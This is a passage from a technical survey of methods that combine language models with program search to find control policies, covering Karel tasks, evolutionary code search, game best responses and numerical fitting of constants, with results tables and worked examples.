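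Liu and colleagues ask for Python because language models have seen far more of it than of Karel. A converter translates the Python by fixed rules. If that fails, the system falls back on the model's own translation, after repairing common slips such as missing brackets. They compared this procedure with simpler ones on all ten tasks, and the averages are as follows:

| What the model writes | Valid programs | Return of the best program |
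|---|---|---|
| Karel only | 73% | 0.70 |
| Python only | 80% | 0.76 |
| Python, then Karel | 90% | 0.77 |

On average, asking for both languages mainly produced more valid programs, and the best program was hardly better than with Python alone. Results differed greatly between tasks. In Snake, only 30% of the programs written directly in Karel were valid, compared with 99% when the model wrote Python first, but the best return was 0.09 either way.

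This is one of the model's programs for DoorKey, slightly tidied:

```python
def run():
    while noMarkersPresent():
        if frontIsClear():
            move()
        else:
            turnLeft()
    pickMarker()
    turnLeft()
    while noMarkersPresent():
        if frontIsClear():
            move()
        else:
            turnLeft()
    putMarker()
```

The plan is right: search for the key, pick it up, search for the goal and put the marker down. But the robot searches poorly. It walks to a wall and then follows the edge of the room, so it can miss a key in one of the four cells that do not touch a wall. After collecting the key, it checks only the cell in front of it and tends to walk past the open door.

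Even this flawed program would be hard to find at random, because with the probabilities above, the grammar generates the five-line search loop about once in 1.4 million attempts. Hill climbing can assemble the loop in stages, but only if each stage scores higher than the one before.

### How long to keep trying

LLM-GS ranks the language model's programs by return and starts a hill climb from each in turn, giving up on a program after k failed edits. A larger k can find rarer improvements but wastes more time on programs that won't improve. The chance of finding the one-in-400 edit in TopOff is 8% with k = 32 and 99% with k = 2,048.

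Scheduled Hill Climbing, the search in LLM-GS, starts with a small k and increases it:

log₂ k(n) = (1 − r(n)) log₂ 32 + r(n) log₂ 2048

r(n) = ½ [1 + sin((2 log n / log N − 1) π/2)]

n is the number of programs tried so far, and N is the total budget of one million programs. As n grows, r rises from 0 to 1. Because 32 = 2⁵ and 2,048 = 2¹¹, the first formula simplifies to k = 2^(5 + 6r). After 1,000 programs, log n is half of log N, so the sine is 0, r is ½ and k is 2⁸ = 256.

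| Programs tried (n) | r | Edits allowed (k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 32 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 256 |
| 10,000 | 0.75 | 724 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 2,048 |

The exact curve of the schedule seems not to matter. Liu and colleagues tried eight versions, replacing the sine and the logarithms with straight lines in every combination, and found no significant differences. A fixed k of 32 worked well for the task CleanHouse and a fixed k of 2,048 for DoorKey, so a schedule helps because the builder doesn't have to know in advance whether a task suits a small or a large k.

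### Results in Karel

Liu and colleagues gave every method up to one million program evaluations per task. Each evaluation runs the program on 32 random layouts and averages the returns, which can be at most 1.0. They ran LLM-GS and hill climbing 32 times each, and LEAPS, HPRL and another latent search five times each.

LLM-GS showed its clearest gain on DoorKey. Most of the older methods levelled off at a return of around 0.5, the return for the key alone, and none solved the task within a million evaluations. LLM-GS started at about 0.5 and reached 1.0 after around 500,000 evaluations. The search kept the two-stage plan and improved the navigation in both stages.

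After the first 32 programs, LLM-GS was ahead of hill climbing on all ten tasks. By the end of the search, it was significantly ahead on eight. On the other two, Harvester and CleanHouse, the language model gave LLM-GS an early lead, but hill climbing eventually caught up.

Solving DoorKey still took about 16 million episodes, with 32 layouts per evaluation. That many episodes are feasible in a fast simulator but not on a physical robot.

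Further experiments on DoorKey and CleanHouse varied one part of the system at a time. Starting from random programs made the search much less efficient, especially on DoorKey. When all the searches started from the language model's programs, hill climbing on syntax trees still beat the latent searches. This supports Carvalho and colleagues' finding, which came from searches that started differently.

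Liu and colleagues also tried leaving the revisions to GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote 32 programs in each of five rounds on DoorKey, and for the revisions it was given either its earlier programs, those programs with their returns, or a step-by-step record of a failed run. The gains levelled off within two rounds, and they conclude that revision by the model alone may not be enough. But the model had a budget of only 160 programs, while the search had about 500,000. In one example, the model received a record showing which line of the program was running at each step, and a single revision then raised the return from 0.5 to 0.81. Newer models, such as the one Weng used on Breakout, can keep improving a program for much longer.

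The model's training data might have included solutions to these tasks. Liu and colleagues point out that the data ended in December 2023, before anyone had published optimal programs for the four hardest tasks. They also tested the model on two tasks they invented. In PathFollow, the robot collects a jagged line of markers without straying from it. In WallAvoider, it puts exactly one marker in every cell that does not touch a wall. They changed only the task description and again found better programs than hill climbing did, with fewer evaluations. This is stronger evidence against memorised answers than the dates, although the model may still have learned Karel's general style from teaching materials.

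### What the function names contribute

*Language Models Speed Up Local Search for Finding Programmatic Policies* (Sadmine, Baier and Lelis, 2024) describes a similar system, built independently, for two-player games. For each new opponent, GPT-3.5 writes five programs in turn, and hill climbing starts from the best one. Every prompt after the first includes feedback from the previous program's match. In the strategy game MicroRTS, the feedback is a sample of ten of the program's actions.

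One of their games has a simple solution that is hard for random search to find. Rangers defend the 60 gates of a park against poachers, using a DSL without loops, so the ideal program is a list of 60 commands. If the current poachers attack only gate 1, a search usually finds `defend(1)`, and adding more commands doesn't improve the result. GPT-3.5 often wrote `defend(1)`, `defend(2)`, `defend(3)`, which was more than it needed to win. The system was defending all 60 gates after fewer than 20 games.

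In MicroRTS, the language model rarely wrote a winning program once the opponents became strong, but its programs were still good starting points for the search. On the largest map, the same search without a language model needed about ten times as many games to reach a win rate of around 60%.

Sadmine and colleagues then gave the DSL's functions meaningless names. For example, they renamed `hasNumberOfUnits(T, N)`, which checks whether the player has N units of type T, to `b1` but left its explanation unchanged. With these names, the system did worse on a small map than the same search without a language model, and fell to the level of a baseline that trains only against its latest opponent.

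A language model can make the search worse because its program replaces a starting point that is usually reasonable. Without the model, each search starts from the best program found against the previous opponent.

The prompt still contained the same full description of every function. Sadmine and colleagues conclude that much of the model's useful knowledge comes from reading the names. A name like `harvest`, unlike `b1`, connects a command to what people have written about strategy games. But GPT-3.5 may also have made more mistakes because it had to keep track of unfamiliar symbols, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. A newer model might make fewer of these mistakes. Either way, builders have good reason to use descriptive names, since they take no extra work.

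Without the ten sample actions as feedback, the system did only about as well as the baselines. LLM-GS benefits from its language model without giving it feedback, but it uses a stronger model and draws 32 programs from it rather than five.

A well-named function helps only if the function itself is useful, and people design those functions. *Scheduling That Speaks* searches a factory-scheduling DSL that already contains established scheduling rules. It uses no language model, only local search for the program's structure and numerical search for its constants. With only 100 episodes, it beat both those rules and PPO. Some of the language model's apparent contribution in MicroRTS may likewise be due to the people who designed commands such as `harvest`.

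### Reusing the parts of failed programs

A program that fails as a whole may contain parts that work. The DoorKey program above fails on many layouts, but its search loop would be useful in other Karel tasks. *InnateCoder* (Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues, 2025) collects such parts before the search begins.

They ask a language model for 100 programs in Karel or 120 in MicroRTS and cut each one into all its sub-programs. The DoorKey program yields the search loop, the if-else inside it, the single actions, and combinations of these. Many of the parts behave identically, so the system tests them on several hundred recorded situations and keeps one from each group that chooses the same actions in all of them. The remaining parts are called options, the usual reinforcement learning term for a skill that an agent can use for several steps.

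Hill climbing then works as before, except that 60% of mutations insert an option instead of a random piece of code. With a set of 5,000 options, the search loop would come up about once in 5,000 draws, compared with once in 1.4 million for random generation. Moraes and Lelis had noted earlier that many random edits change a program's text without changing what it does, and filtering by behaviour also helps with this problem.

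InnateCoder often needed far fewer episodes than plain hill climbing, in both Karel and MicroRTS. To test whether options from other sources would work as well, Moraes and colleagues built one set from random programs and another from the best programs the search had found so far. In MicroRTS, both sets did worse than using no options, so InnateCoder's gain there depends on what the language model writes and not merely on reusing code. In Karel, the options from random programs beat plain hill climbing on DoorKey and one other task, probably because people had tuned the probabilities in the Karel grammar by hand.

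Moraes and colleagues also tested the best of the model's complete programs without any search, and it performed badly on every task. Liu and colleagues' best programs averaged 0.77 before the search, but their version of Karel has more forgiving rules. A robot that walks into a wall just turns around, whereas in the version that Moraes and colleagues use, the episode ends with a negative reward, so careless programs that survive in Liu and colleagues' version would fail.

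Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 did not noticeably reduce performance, but the number of options did matter. On one MicroRTS map, sets of 300 to 1,400 options did worse than a set of 5,000, and increasing the set to 30,000 brought no further gain. These results fit the idea that the search needs a varied supply of sensible parts more than one excellent program.

InnateCoder's programs, synthesized with the combined options from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, had an average winning rate of 63% against the winners of three MicroRTS competitions. Two of those winners are programs written by people, and the third is a neural agent.

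### Neural guide or language model

None of these three language-model studies compares its system with NDPS. Sadmine and colleagues left out policies such as decision trees, which researchers usually derive from a trained neural policy, because they were unsure how a language model could speed up methods that depend on a neural guide. The baselines in *InnateCoder* also leave out LLM-GS, so there is no direct comparison between the language-model systems.

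A comparison with NDPS would be difficult because the tasks differ. A Karel program contains no numbers except loop counts, while the racing programs depend on finely tuned constants, which NDPS fits to the neural driver's actions. Liu and colleagues expect LLM-GS to be hard to apply to low-level control such as motor torques. A language model could probably write the structure of a racing controller, but another method might have to set the constants.

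A neural guide has its own weakness, which Moraes and colleagues call the representation gap. The neural policy may behave in ways that no program in the DSL can reproduce, and a search that tries to imitate that behavior can end up among poor programs. A fair test would give both methods the same racing tracks, template and numerical search, and would count the laps needed to train the neural driver.

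## Evolving a population of policy programs

LLM-GS and InnateCoder use a language model only before the search starts, and then edit programs at random. In evolutionary code search, the language model makes the edits throughout, and the system keeps a pool of scored programs instead of a single current one:

```
pool = starting programs with their scores
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parents = select(pool)                  # better programs more often
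    child = model(task, parents, instruction)
    if child runs:
        score = average return over several episodes
        add child to pool
    drop the weakest programs
return the best program
```

The instruction might be to repair a weakness in one parent, adjust its constants, or combine what two parents have in common. These changes are called mutation and crossover, terms borrowed from biology.

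Selection has to favour good programs without always choosing the best. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) ranks a pool of 16 programs by score and chooses the program at rank r as a parent with probability proportional to e^(−cr). If c is 0.5 (an invented value), the top two programs supply 63% of the parents and the bottom eight supply 2%. A larger c improves the leading programs faster, but the pool soon fills with variations on one idea.

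Dividing the population into groups helps preserve variety. In an island scheme, several groups, called islands, evolve independently, so a strategy that takes over one island doesn't displace the programs on the others. The system periodically empties the weakest islands and restarts them with the best programs from elsewhere. MAP-Elites, an alternative, groups programs by features such as length and keeps the best in each group, so a short program doesn't have to outscore a long one to survive.

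The method comes from mathematics. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). FunSearch pairs a language model with an automatic evaluator, and they used it to beat the best known results on several problems. In 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a larger system of the same type that can evolve code in any programming language. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it uses techniques such as islands and MAP-Elites. Evolving policies instead of mathematical constructions mainly requires changing the evaluator so that it runs each program in an environment and reports the return.

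### A pendulum and a ball in a cup

Bosio and Mueller followed FunSearch's design closely and used ten islands. Each prompt contains two good programs from one island, labelled `policy_v0` and `policy_v1`, and the header of `policy_v2`, whose body the model writes. The prompt includes no recordings of play, so the model can learn only from the surviving programs.

Their pendulum has a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the controller must swing it back and forth to build up energy and then balance it upright. This is the best program from the search, with the observations given names and the two branches swapped:

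```python
def policy(obs):
    cosine, sine, velocity = obs
    x = np.arctan2(-sine, cosine)
    if abs(x) >= 0.5:
        return np.sign(velocity)
    return 5 * x - 0.9 * velocity
```

The three observations are the cosine and sine of the angle from upright, and the angular velocity. Far from upright, the program pushes as hard as it can in the direction the pendulum is moving, which adds energy. Within 0.5 radians (29 degrees) of upright, it switches to ordinary feedback. If the pendulum has tipped by 0.1 radians and is falling further at 0.2 radians per second, x is −0.1 and the action is −0.5 − 0.18 = −0.68, which pushes the pendulum back towards upright.

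Bosio and Mueller appear to drop the minus sign inside `arctan2` when they restate the program as a formula. They write the feedback as 5θ − 0.9θ̇, which under their own equation of motion would push a tipped pendulum further over, so the code is the safer version to reuse.

Their other task is to catch a ball on a string by moving a cup. The best program contains conditions that can never be true, such as the cup having passed 0.8 when it can only reach 0.25. Bosio and Mueller watched the program play and noticed that the ball often hit the side of the cup. They added two lines that lower the cup slightly when the ball is above it, and the program then failed far less often in 10,000 test episodes. The search had generated about 10,000 programs without making this correction.

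A run took about ten hours on one graphics card. The researchers had to adjust both reward functions by trial and error, and did not compare the controllers with neural ones.

### Three ways to evolve a lunar lander

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, made that comparison on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land gently on a pad. At each step, the policy receives eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt, and fires one of three engines or none. They asked whether evolved code can match reinforcement learning, which evolution strategy works best, and whether the code is easier to interpret than a neural network.

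The strategies differ mainly in their prompts. In FunSearch, the prompt lists programs from worse to better, and the model has to write the next one. Evolution of Heuristics (EoH) alternates between five instructions, which range from exploring new ideas to changing parameters. EvoEngineer adds to the prompt episode statistics, a description of how the program failed, and hints about the task. All three used GPT-4o with a pool of ten programs and scored each program on ten episodes. An episode counts as a success if its return is at least 200.

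| Method | Budget | Average return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 million environment steps | 214 | 60% |
| FunSearch | about 45 model calls | 9 | 22% |
| EoH | about 45 model calls | 6 | 16% |
| EvoEngineer | about 45 model calls | 67 | 40% |
| EvoEngineer, longer run | about 200 calls, 1 million steps | 144 | 70% |

Guo and colleagues emphasise that the evolved program succeeded more often than PPO, but the evidence for this is thin. They give no spread for the longer run, and if they measured success rates over ten episodes, as they did the scores, the program made only one more successful landing than PPO.

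The averages also suggest that the program's failures are worse than PPO's. If successful landings earn 240 points on average under both policies, the program's failures would average about −80, which suggests crashes, while PPO's would average about 175, just short of the threshold. PPO would probably be the safer choice for a real spacecraft.

EvoEngineer's advantage over the other strategies comes at least partly from the extra information in its prompts. Guo and colleagues likewise conclude that both context and the structure of the evolution matter. Evolution also had little chance to do much in 45 calls. As evidence of interpretability, they point to the program itself, which has 59 lines, while PPO's network has about 10,000 weights. The program divides the descent into three altitude bands and fires the main engine when the craft falls faster than a limit, which tightens from 1.0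 to 0.5 to 0.2 as the craft nears the ground.

### Showing the model pictures of behaviour

Hu and colleagues also built on EoH, and added images of what each program did, such as several frames of a landing stacked in one picture. They used four instructions. In two of them, the model describes the behaviour shown in the images, finds its faults and then revises either the program's logic or its parameters. In the other two, it writes either a fundamentally different strategy or a program that generalises from its parents.

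The system, called MLES, was tested on Lunar Lander and on Car Racing, where the policy steers, accelerates and brakes using an image of the track. Each run made 2,000 requests to GPT-4o-mini, which cost about $0.42 for Car Racing. The evaluator scored every program on five landings or four tracks, and PPO received the same total number of episodes. Final tests used ten other randomly generated environments. In Lunar Lander, a training score above 1 means that every landing succeeded, with a bonus for saving fuel. In Car Racing, a score of 100 means that the policy completed every track.

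| Method | Lunar Lander, training | Lunar Lander, test | Car Racing, training | Car Racing, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.63 | 0.65 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| EoH, without images | 1.05 | 0.78 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| MLES, with images | 1.09 | 0.82 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| PPO | 1.03 | 0.85 | 99.2 | 94.5 |

MLES and PPO perform about equally well, and both clearly outperform EoH in Car Racing. Images may not be essential to MLES's advantage over EoH. In a separate test on Lunar Lander, two generations of revision improved the best program by 1.2% without any record of behaviour, by 3.6% with the craft's coordinates as text, and by 4.4% with an image.

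Removing the two instructions that use images left the Lunar Lander score at 0.629, the same as the starting program's, so 2,000 requests for new or combined strategies brought no improvement. Removing the two that ask for new strategies barely lowered the Lunar Lander score, from 1.090 to 1.081, but lowered the Car Racing score from 98.7 to 85.2. Variety therefore seems to matter more in Car Racing, the harder task, although each result is an average of only three runs.

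The starting program mattered too. When Hu and colleagues left it out, GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.67 in Lunar Lander and 92 in Car Racing. The newer GPT-5-mini reached 1.01 and 100 without the starting program.

A population also gives the builder more than one usable policy. Hu and colleagues had all 16 programs in the final pool vote on each action, which raised the test score from 0.82 to 0.90. In Car Racing, they averaged the programs' outputs instead, and the score rose from 96.4 to 97.9. But anyone who wants to understand a decision then has to read all 16 programs.

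### Best responses in games with opponents

In a two-player game, a program's score depends on its opponent. A best response is a policy that earns the highest expected return against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the best response to an opponent who always plays rock is to always play paper, but that policy loses to an opponent who always plays scissors.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) turn this chase into a method for finding robust policies:

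1. Play all the policies found so far against each other and record the average results.
2. Work out a mixture σ of these policies that none of them can beat.
3. Find a best response to the mixture, π* ∈ argmax E[u(π, π′)], where u is the return of π against an opponent π′ drawn from σ.
4. Add this policy to the set and repeat.

The method starts with "always rock", then adds "always paper" and then "always scissors". The mixture is now one third of each, and no policy can beat it on average.

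The third step usually requires training a neural network over many games. In Code-Space Response Oracles (CSRO), Hennes and colleagues have Gemini 2.5 Pro write a program instead. The model receives the rules and either the source code of the opponents in the mixture or written summaries of their strategies. With the source code, it can work out an opponent's strategy by reading, whereas a neural learner can discover that strategy only by playing against the opponent.

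Hennes and colleagues tried three ways to produce the program, so their experiment directly tests whether a population is worth having. ZeroShot accepts the model's first attempt. LinearRefinement revises one program up to ten times while it is losing to the mixture. AlphaEvolve evolves separate groups of programs and scores each program by its return against the mixture.

The experiments consisted of 20 rounds of PSRO in two games. A match of repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors has 1,000 throws, and the test opponents were 43 programs from past competitions. Leduc poker uses six cards and two rounds of betting, and a match has 100 hands. The test opponents were a near-optimal player computed with CFR+, a player who always calls, and a player who folds whenever possible. The table gives the average return against these opponents, the loss to the toughest one, and the difference between the two.

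| Game | Method | Average return | Worst loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | AlphaEvolve, summaries | 50.5 | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | LinearRefinement, summaries | 99.3 | 31.6 | 67.7 |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | LinearRefinement, code of top five opponents | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | ZeroShot, summaries | 130.2 | 66.7 | 63.5 |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | PSRO with a neural network | −108.9 | 423.2 | −532.1 |
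| Leduc poker | AlphaEvolve | 49.3 | 4.4 | 44.9 |
| Leduc poker | LinearRefinement | 43.8 | 9.8 | 34.0 |
| Leduc poker | ZeroShot | 40.4 | 19.6 | 20.7 |
| Leduc poker | PSRO with a neural network | 13.3 | 58.4 | −45.0 |
| Leduc poker | CFR+ | 39.8 | 0.0 | 39.8 |

In poker, more search gave better results. AlphaEvolve's policies even earned a higher average than CFR+, mainly because they won more from the player who always calls (110 compared with 62).

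In Rock-Paper-Scissors, AlphaEvolve's worst loss was smaller than any other method's, but it won the least from weak opponents, and revising a single program gave a better overall result. Hennes and colleagues point out that weak opponents gradually drop out of the PSRO mixture, so the score stops rewarding policies for exploiting them. AlphaEvolve optimised this score harder than the other methods, but the tests still rewarded exploiting weak opponents. AlphaEvolve had only three runs, so its advantage in worst loss is well within the noise.

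The neural baseline is a weak test in Rock-Paper-Scissors, where random play would have averaged about 0. A language model that chooses every throw itself is a stronger baseline. It achieved a difference of 126.0, about the same as the best version of CSRO, but needed 1,000 model calls per match.

Information about the opponents was essential. Without it, ZeroShot's worst loss was 614. Summaries of the opponents sometimes worked better than their source code. In a single attempt with all opponents in the prompt, summaries gave a difference of 63.5 and code gave −54.3, perhaps because so much code is hard to use in one pass.

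The strongest individual Rock-Paper-Scissors program came from LinearRefinement and averaged 238, which would have placed it between second and third in the competition. It runs 32 predictors of the opponent's next throw and weights each predictor's vote by the fifth power of its recent score. A predictor with a score of 10 therefore outweighs one with a score of 5 by 32 to 1, so the program quickly shifts to whichever predictor is working.

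The best poker program estimates how often the opponent folds. Simplified, it values a raise at

f × pot + (1 − f) × E,

where f is the chance of a fold and E is the expected result if the opponent calls. Against a player who always folds, f approaches 1 and the program bluffs with any hand. Against one who always calls, f approaches 0 and it raises only with strong cards.

### Responding to another program's code

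Two programs could also read each other while they play. Game theorists call a stable outcome between such programs a program equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does. But if both players submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, cooperation is stable, because a player who submits anything else loses the partner's cooperation. Neural policies are poorly suited to reading each other, since one network would have to take in and interpret all the other's weights.

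In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give one agent's program to the language model o4-mini, which writes a program in response and revises it using error messages and records of play. The agents then swap roles. The finished program does not take the other agent's code as input, so the model has to write a new one if the partner changes.

They first tried three games in which two players each choose one of three actions and receive the same payoff. These are the payoffs in the Climbing Game:

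| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Play B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Play C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

If both players choose B, neither can gain by changing alone, so strict best responses would stay at 7. But Lin and colleagues' programs reached 11 each almost immediately. The model may have picked the best joint outcome from the payoff table instead of responding to its partner's code, or the starting programs may have been favourable.

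In Level-Based Foraging, two agents on a grid must stand beside a piece of food and load it at the same time. The results were unstable and worsened late in the run, so Lin and colleagues kept the pair of programs from the sixteenth step, which had the best average. Each response was to the partner's latest program alone, whereas PSRO also keeps earlier policies.

### When a population is worth its cost

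These studies offer little evidence that the gains come from the population, apart from the comparison in CSRO, which favours AlphaEvolve in one game and single-program revision in the other. Guo et al. and Hu et al. compare evolutionary methods with each other and with neural agents, but not with one program revised the same number of times. For tasks other than control, *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) cites work in which simple baselines match elaborate evolutionary systems.

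Evolving a population makes most sense when evaluation is automatic and takes little compute, and the builder doesn't know which kind of strategy will work. It can also save time, because the system can write and test several programs at once. In Car Racing, Hu and colleagues needed about 20 seconds to generate each program and 45 seconds to evaluate it. Processing 2,000 programs one after another would have taken 36 hours, but running eight processes in parallel cut this to about six and a half.

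However, the total amount of evaluation does not shrink. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that in AlphaEvolve it grows in proportion to the number of model calls. Car Racing needed 8,000 episodes, which would be impractical on most physical robots. If a recording clearly shows what went wrong, as in Codex's Breakout runs, starting by revising one program takes fewer evaluations than evolving a population.

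Better models can also reduce the need for a large search. In Car Racing, GPT-5-mini matched GPT-4o-mini's final score after 346 requests instead of 2,000. In Lunar Lander, however, GPT-5-mini never caught up with GPT-4o-mini when both started from the same program.

### Lost variety, swollen programs and lucky seeds

Pelleriti and colleagues examined 121 evolutionary runs of 100 steps each, on mathematical constructions and competitive programming. None involved control policies, but the search procedures are similar. In a typical run, only four to six edits separated the starting program from the best one, and most of the search budget went to branches that contributed nothing to it. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the run. A search can therefore keep producing new programs while reusing discarded code, so it helps to check for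 repeated code as well as track the best score.

Programs can also accumulate code. In the mathematical tasks, the best program typically ended a third longer than the starting program, with 70% more numerical constants. The competitive programming solutions, which started out large, stayed about the same size. Old material can survive even when it does nothing, like the impossible tests in the ball-in-cup program. In the poker program, the function that starts a new game has a comment about adapting a "bravery" parameter, but the function only records which player is which. Builders can limit this build-up by penalising length or, as Weng did, by simplifying programs at intervals.

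Selecting programs for their lucky seeds is harder to notice because it makes the results look better. Suppose that 200 programs are equally good, that their returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 100, and that the builder scores each program on ten random episodes. Each average has a standard error of 100/√10, or about 32. By luck alone, the highest of the 200 averages will typically be 2.75 standard errors, or 87 points, above the programs' true mean return.

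Using the same episodes for every program makes the comparison fairer, but the search can overfit to them. MLES's Lunar Lander score fell from 1.09 on the five landings used for selection to 0.82 on new ones. In competitive programming, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a system lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests while its public score improved. A builder can reduce this overfitting by running the best few programs on new seeds before choosing between them, but still needs a hidden final test, like that of Zhang and colleagues, to measure the winner.

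## Leaving parts of the program to enumeration or numerical search

In evolutionary search, the language model writes both the structure of a program and the numbers in it. In Bosio and Mueller's pendulum controller, the structure is the switch from pushing to feedback near the top, and the numbers are the switching angle of 0.5 and the gains of 5 and 0.9. A model can recall the structure from textbooks, but the best numbers depend on the pendulum's mass and motor, so the model has to guess them. If it guesses badly, the search gives a good structure a low score and may discard it.

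*Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) compares evolutionary search with and without a step that tunes the numbers in each new program. This step replaces every number with an adjustable parameter. A simple numerical search then changes the parameters at random for 100 rounds, keeping the changes that help, before the program receives its score. Both versions used a small open model (7 billion parameters) and ran for the same amount of time. The highest possible return is 1,000.

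| Task | Motor commands | Return, model's numbers | Return, fitted numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1 | 533 | 591 |
| Ball in cup | 2 | 575 | 755 |
| Cheetah (running) | 6 | 159 | 252 |
| Quadruped (walking) | 12 | 62 | 181 |
| Unitree A1 robot (walking backwards) | 12 | 34 | 153 |

The fitted pendulum program has almost the same structure as the earlier one. It switches at 0.48 radians, with gains of 9.4 and 2.7.

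Bosio and colleagues also report better sample efficiency, but they measure it in programs generated, not environment steps. If each of the 100 rounds runs ten episodes, fitting one program takes 1,000 episodes. In their set-up this adds no time, because the processor runs the simulations while the graphics cards generate the next programs.

*A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which even a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, guessed poor constants. The task was to write an algorithm that finds the lowest point of a function with many valleys. One of the model's three proposals gave the search a random kick at intervals to get it out of a valley. With the model's own constants, this proposal had the largest error, 39.6, compared with 10.4 for the best. After a numerical optimizer set the constants, its error was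 1.57, the lowest of the three.

This is one selected example, but it suggests fitting the numbers before ranking the structures. *LLM4Branch* (2026) does this in an evolutionary search for rules that help an integer programming solver choose its next step. It fits each program's numbers before adding the program to the database from which the model draws parents.

### When the model writes the numbers too

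Fitting constants separately matters less when the policy only chooses between a few actions. For Atari games, Ahmed and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write complete controllers. They told the model in the prompt that nothing else would set the constants. Each run had 20 episodes, with one model call per episode.

The Pong revision that raised the score from −8 to +18 changed both the program's structure and its numbers. A numerical search could have found the smaller tolerance, but it could not have added the code that aims the paddle ahead of the ball. The lead of five ticks looks like a guess, since the comment beside it uses ten in its example.

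In all six games, the code policies scored higher than PPO trained for 100,000 environment steps. PPO trained for 20 million steps scored higher than the code policies at Pong, Breakout and Freeway, but lower at Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. The code policies used fewer than 60,000 steps in most games. However, each of their scores is the median, over three runs, of the best single episode in each run, which overstates the performance of programs whose results vary.

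Most revisions did not help, and the best program typically appeared in the fifth episode. Of the 360 episodes, 72% scored below the best program found so far in that run, and 28% scored more than a quarter lower than the previous episode. Some of these drops are probably due to bad luck in a single game. The procedure also contributes, because the model always revises the latest program, even when an earlier one was better.

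Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, saw a similar pattern when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote controllers for a simulated steel-rolling mill. Half of their 52 runs had found their best program by the fourth round. When the total number of rounds was fixed, splitting them into several runs of 10 to 20 rounds worked about as well as any other split. Single attempts did clearly worse, and runs of 30 rounds wasted effort.

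According to Ahmed and colleagues, the bad revisions sometimes replaced control logic that worked. Changing only the constants avoids that risk. They tested this on Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. The model's controllers survived the full 20,000-step test after 21,419 steps of interaction, while PPO needed about 2 million steps to play comparably well.

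The researchers then changed the game's physics in eight ways. Without adjustment, all the controllers still worked under stronger gravity, drag, a sudden increase in gravity and a narrower gap. Where a controller failed, a numerical search refitted its constants without calling the model again. This restored full survival in three of five cases and improved the other two.

Refitting the controller's numbers could not restore successful play when gravity was reversed. The controller flaps when the bird is more than a set distance, such as 30 pixels, below the middle of the gap. Refitting can change that distance but not the direction of the comparison, so someone would have to rewrite the rule.

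### Features from the model, weights from random search

Robots with several motors need a number for every motor at every moment, so the constants matter much more. For ten tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, Ahmed and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write only a list of features, the quantities that might be useful for control. A numerical search set the weights that turn them into motor commands:

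action = clip(W φ̂(o, t), a_min, a_max)

Here o is the observation, t is the number of steps since the episode began, and φ(o, t) is the list of features. The hat means that we subtract each feature's running average and then divide by its standard deviation. W is a table with one row per motor and one column per feature, and "clip" limits each command to the permitted range.

This example of the calculation uses three features from the model's program for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot: body pitch, forward speed and a clock, sin(0.3t). The numbers below are invented, except for the 0.3 in the pitch formula.

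Suppose the body is pitched by 0.15 radians. The program limits large values with the function tanh, so the feature is tanh(0.15/0.3) = 0.46. If it has averaged 0.06 so far, with a standard deviation of 0.20, its normalized value is (0.46 − 0.06)/0.20 = 2. Let the other two normalized features be 1 and −0.5. For two of the motors:

| | Weight on pitch | Weight on speed | Weight on clock | Sum | Command |
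|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back thigh | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.8 + 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Front thigh | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.7 | 1 (clipped) |

The weights come from Augmented Random Search, which Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) introduced in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*. In each round it does the following:

1. Generate several random tables δₖ of the same size as W.
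2. Run one episode with W + νδₖ and one with W − νδₖ, where ν is a small number, and record the returns rₖ⁺ and rₖ⁻.
3. Keep the b tables whose better episode scored highest.
4. Update W to W + (α / bσ) Σₖ (rₖ⁺ − rₖ⁻) δₖ, where α sets the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the returns used.

If adding δₖ gives a reward of 300 and subtracting it gives 200, W moves in the direction of δₖ. The search changes every weight by similar amounts, so without normalization, a feature that ranges from 90 to 100 would affect the motors far more than one that ranges from −1 to 1.

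The model received 40 recorded transitions from random actions and wrote six feature lists per task. It got no scores and did not revise the lists, so the result is the best of six independent attempts.

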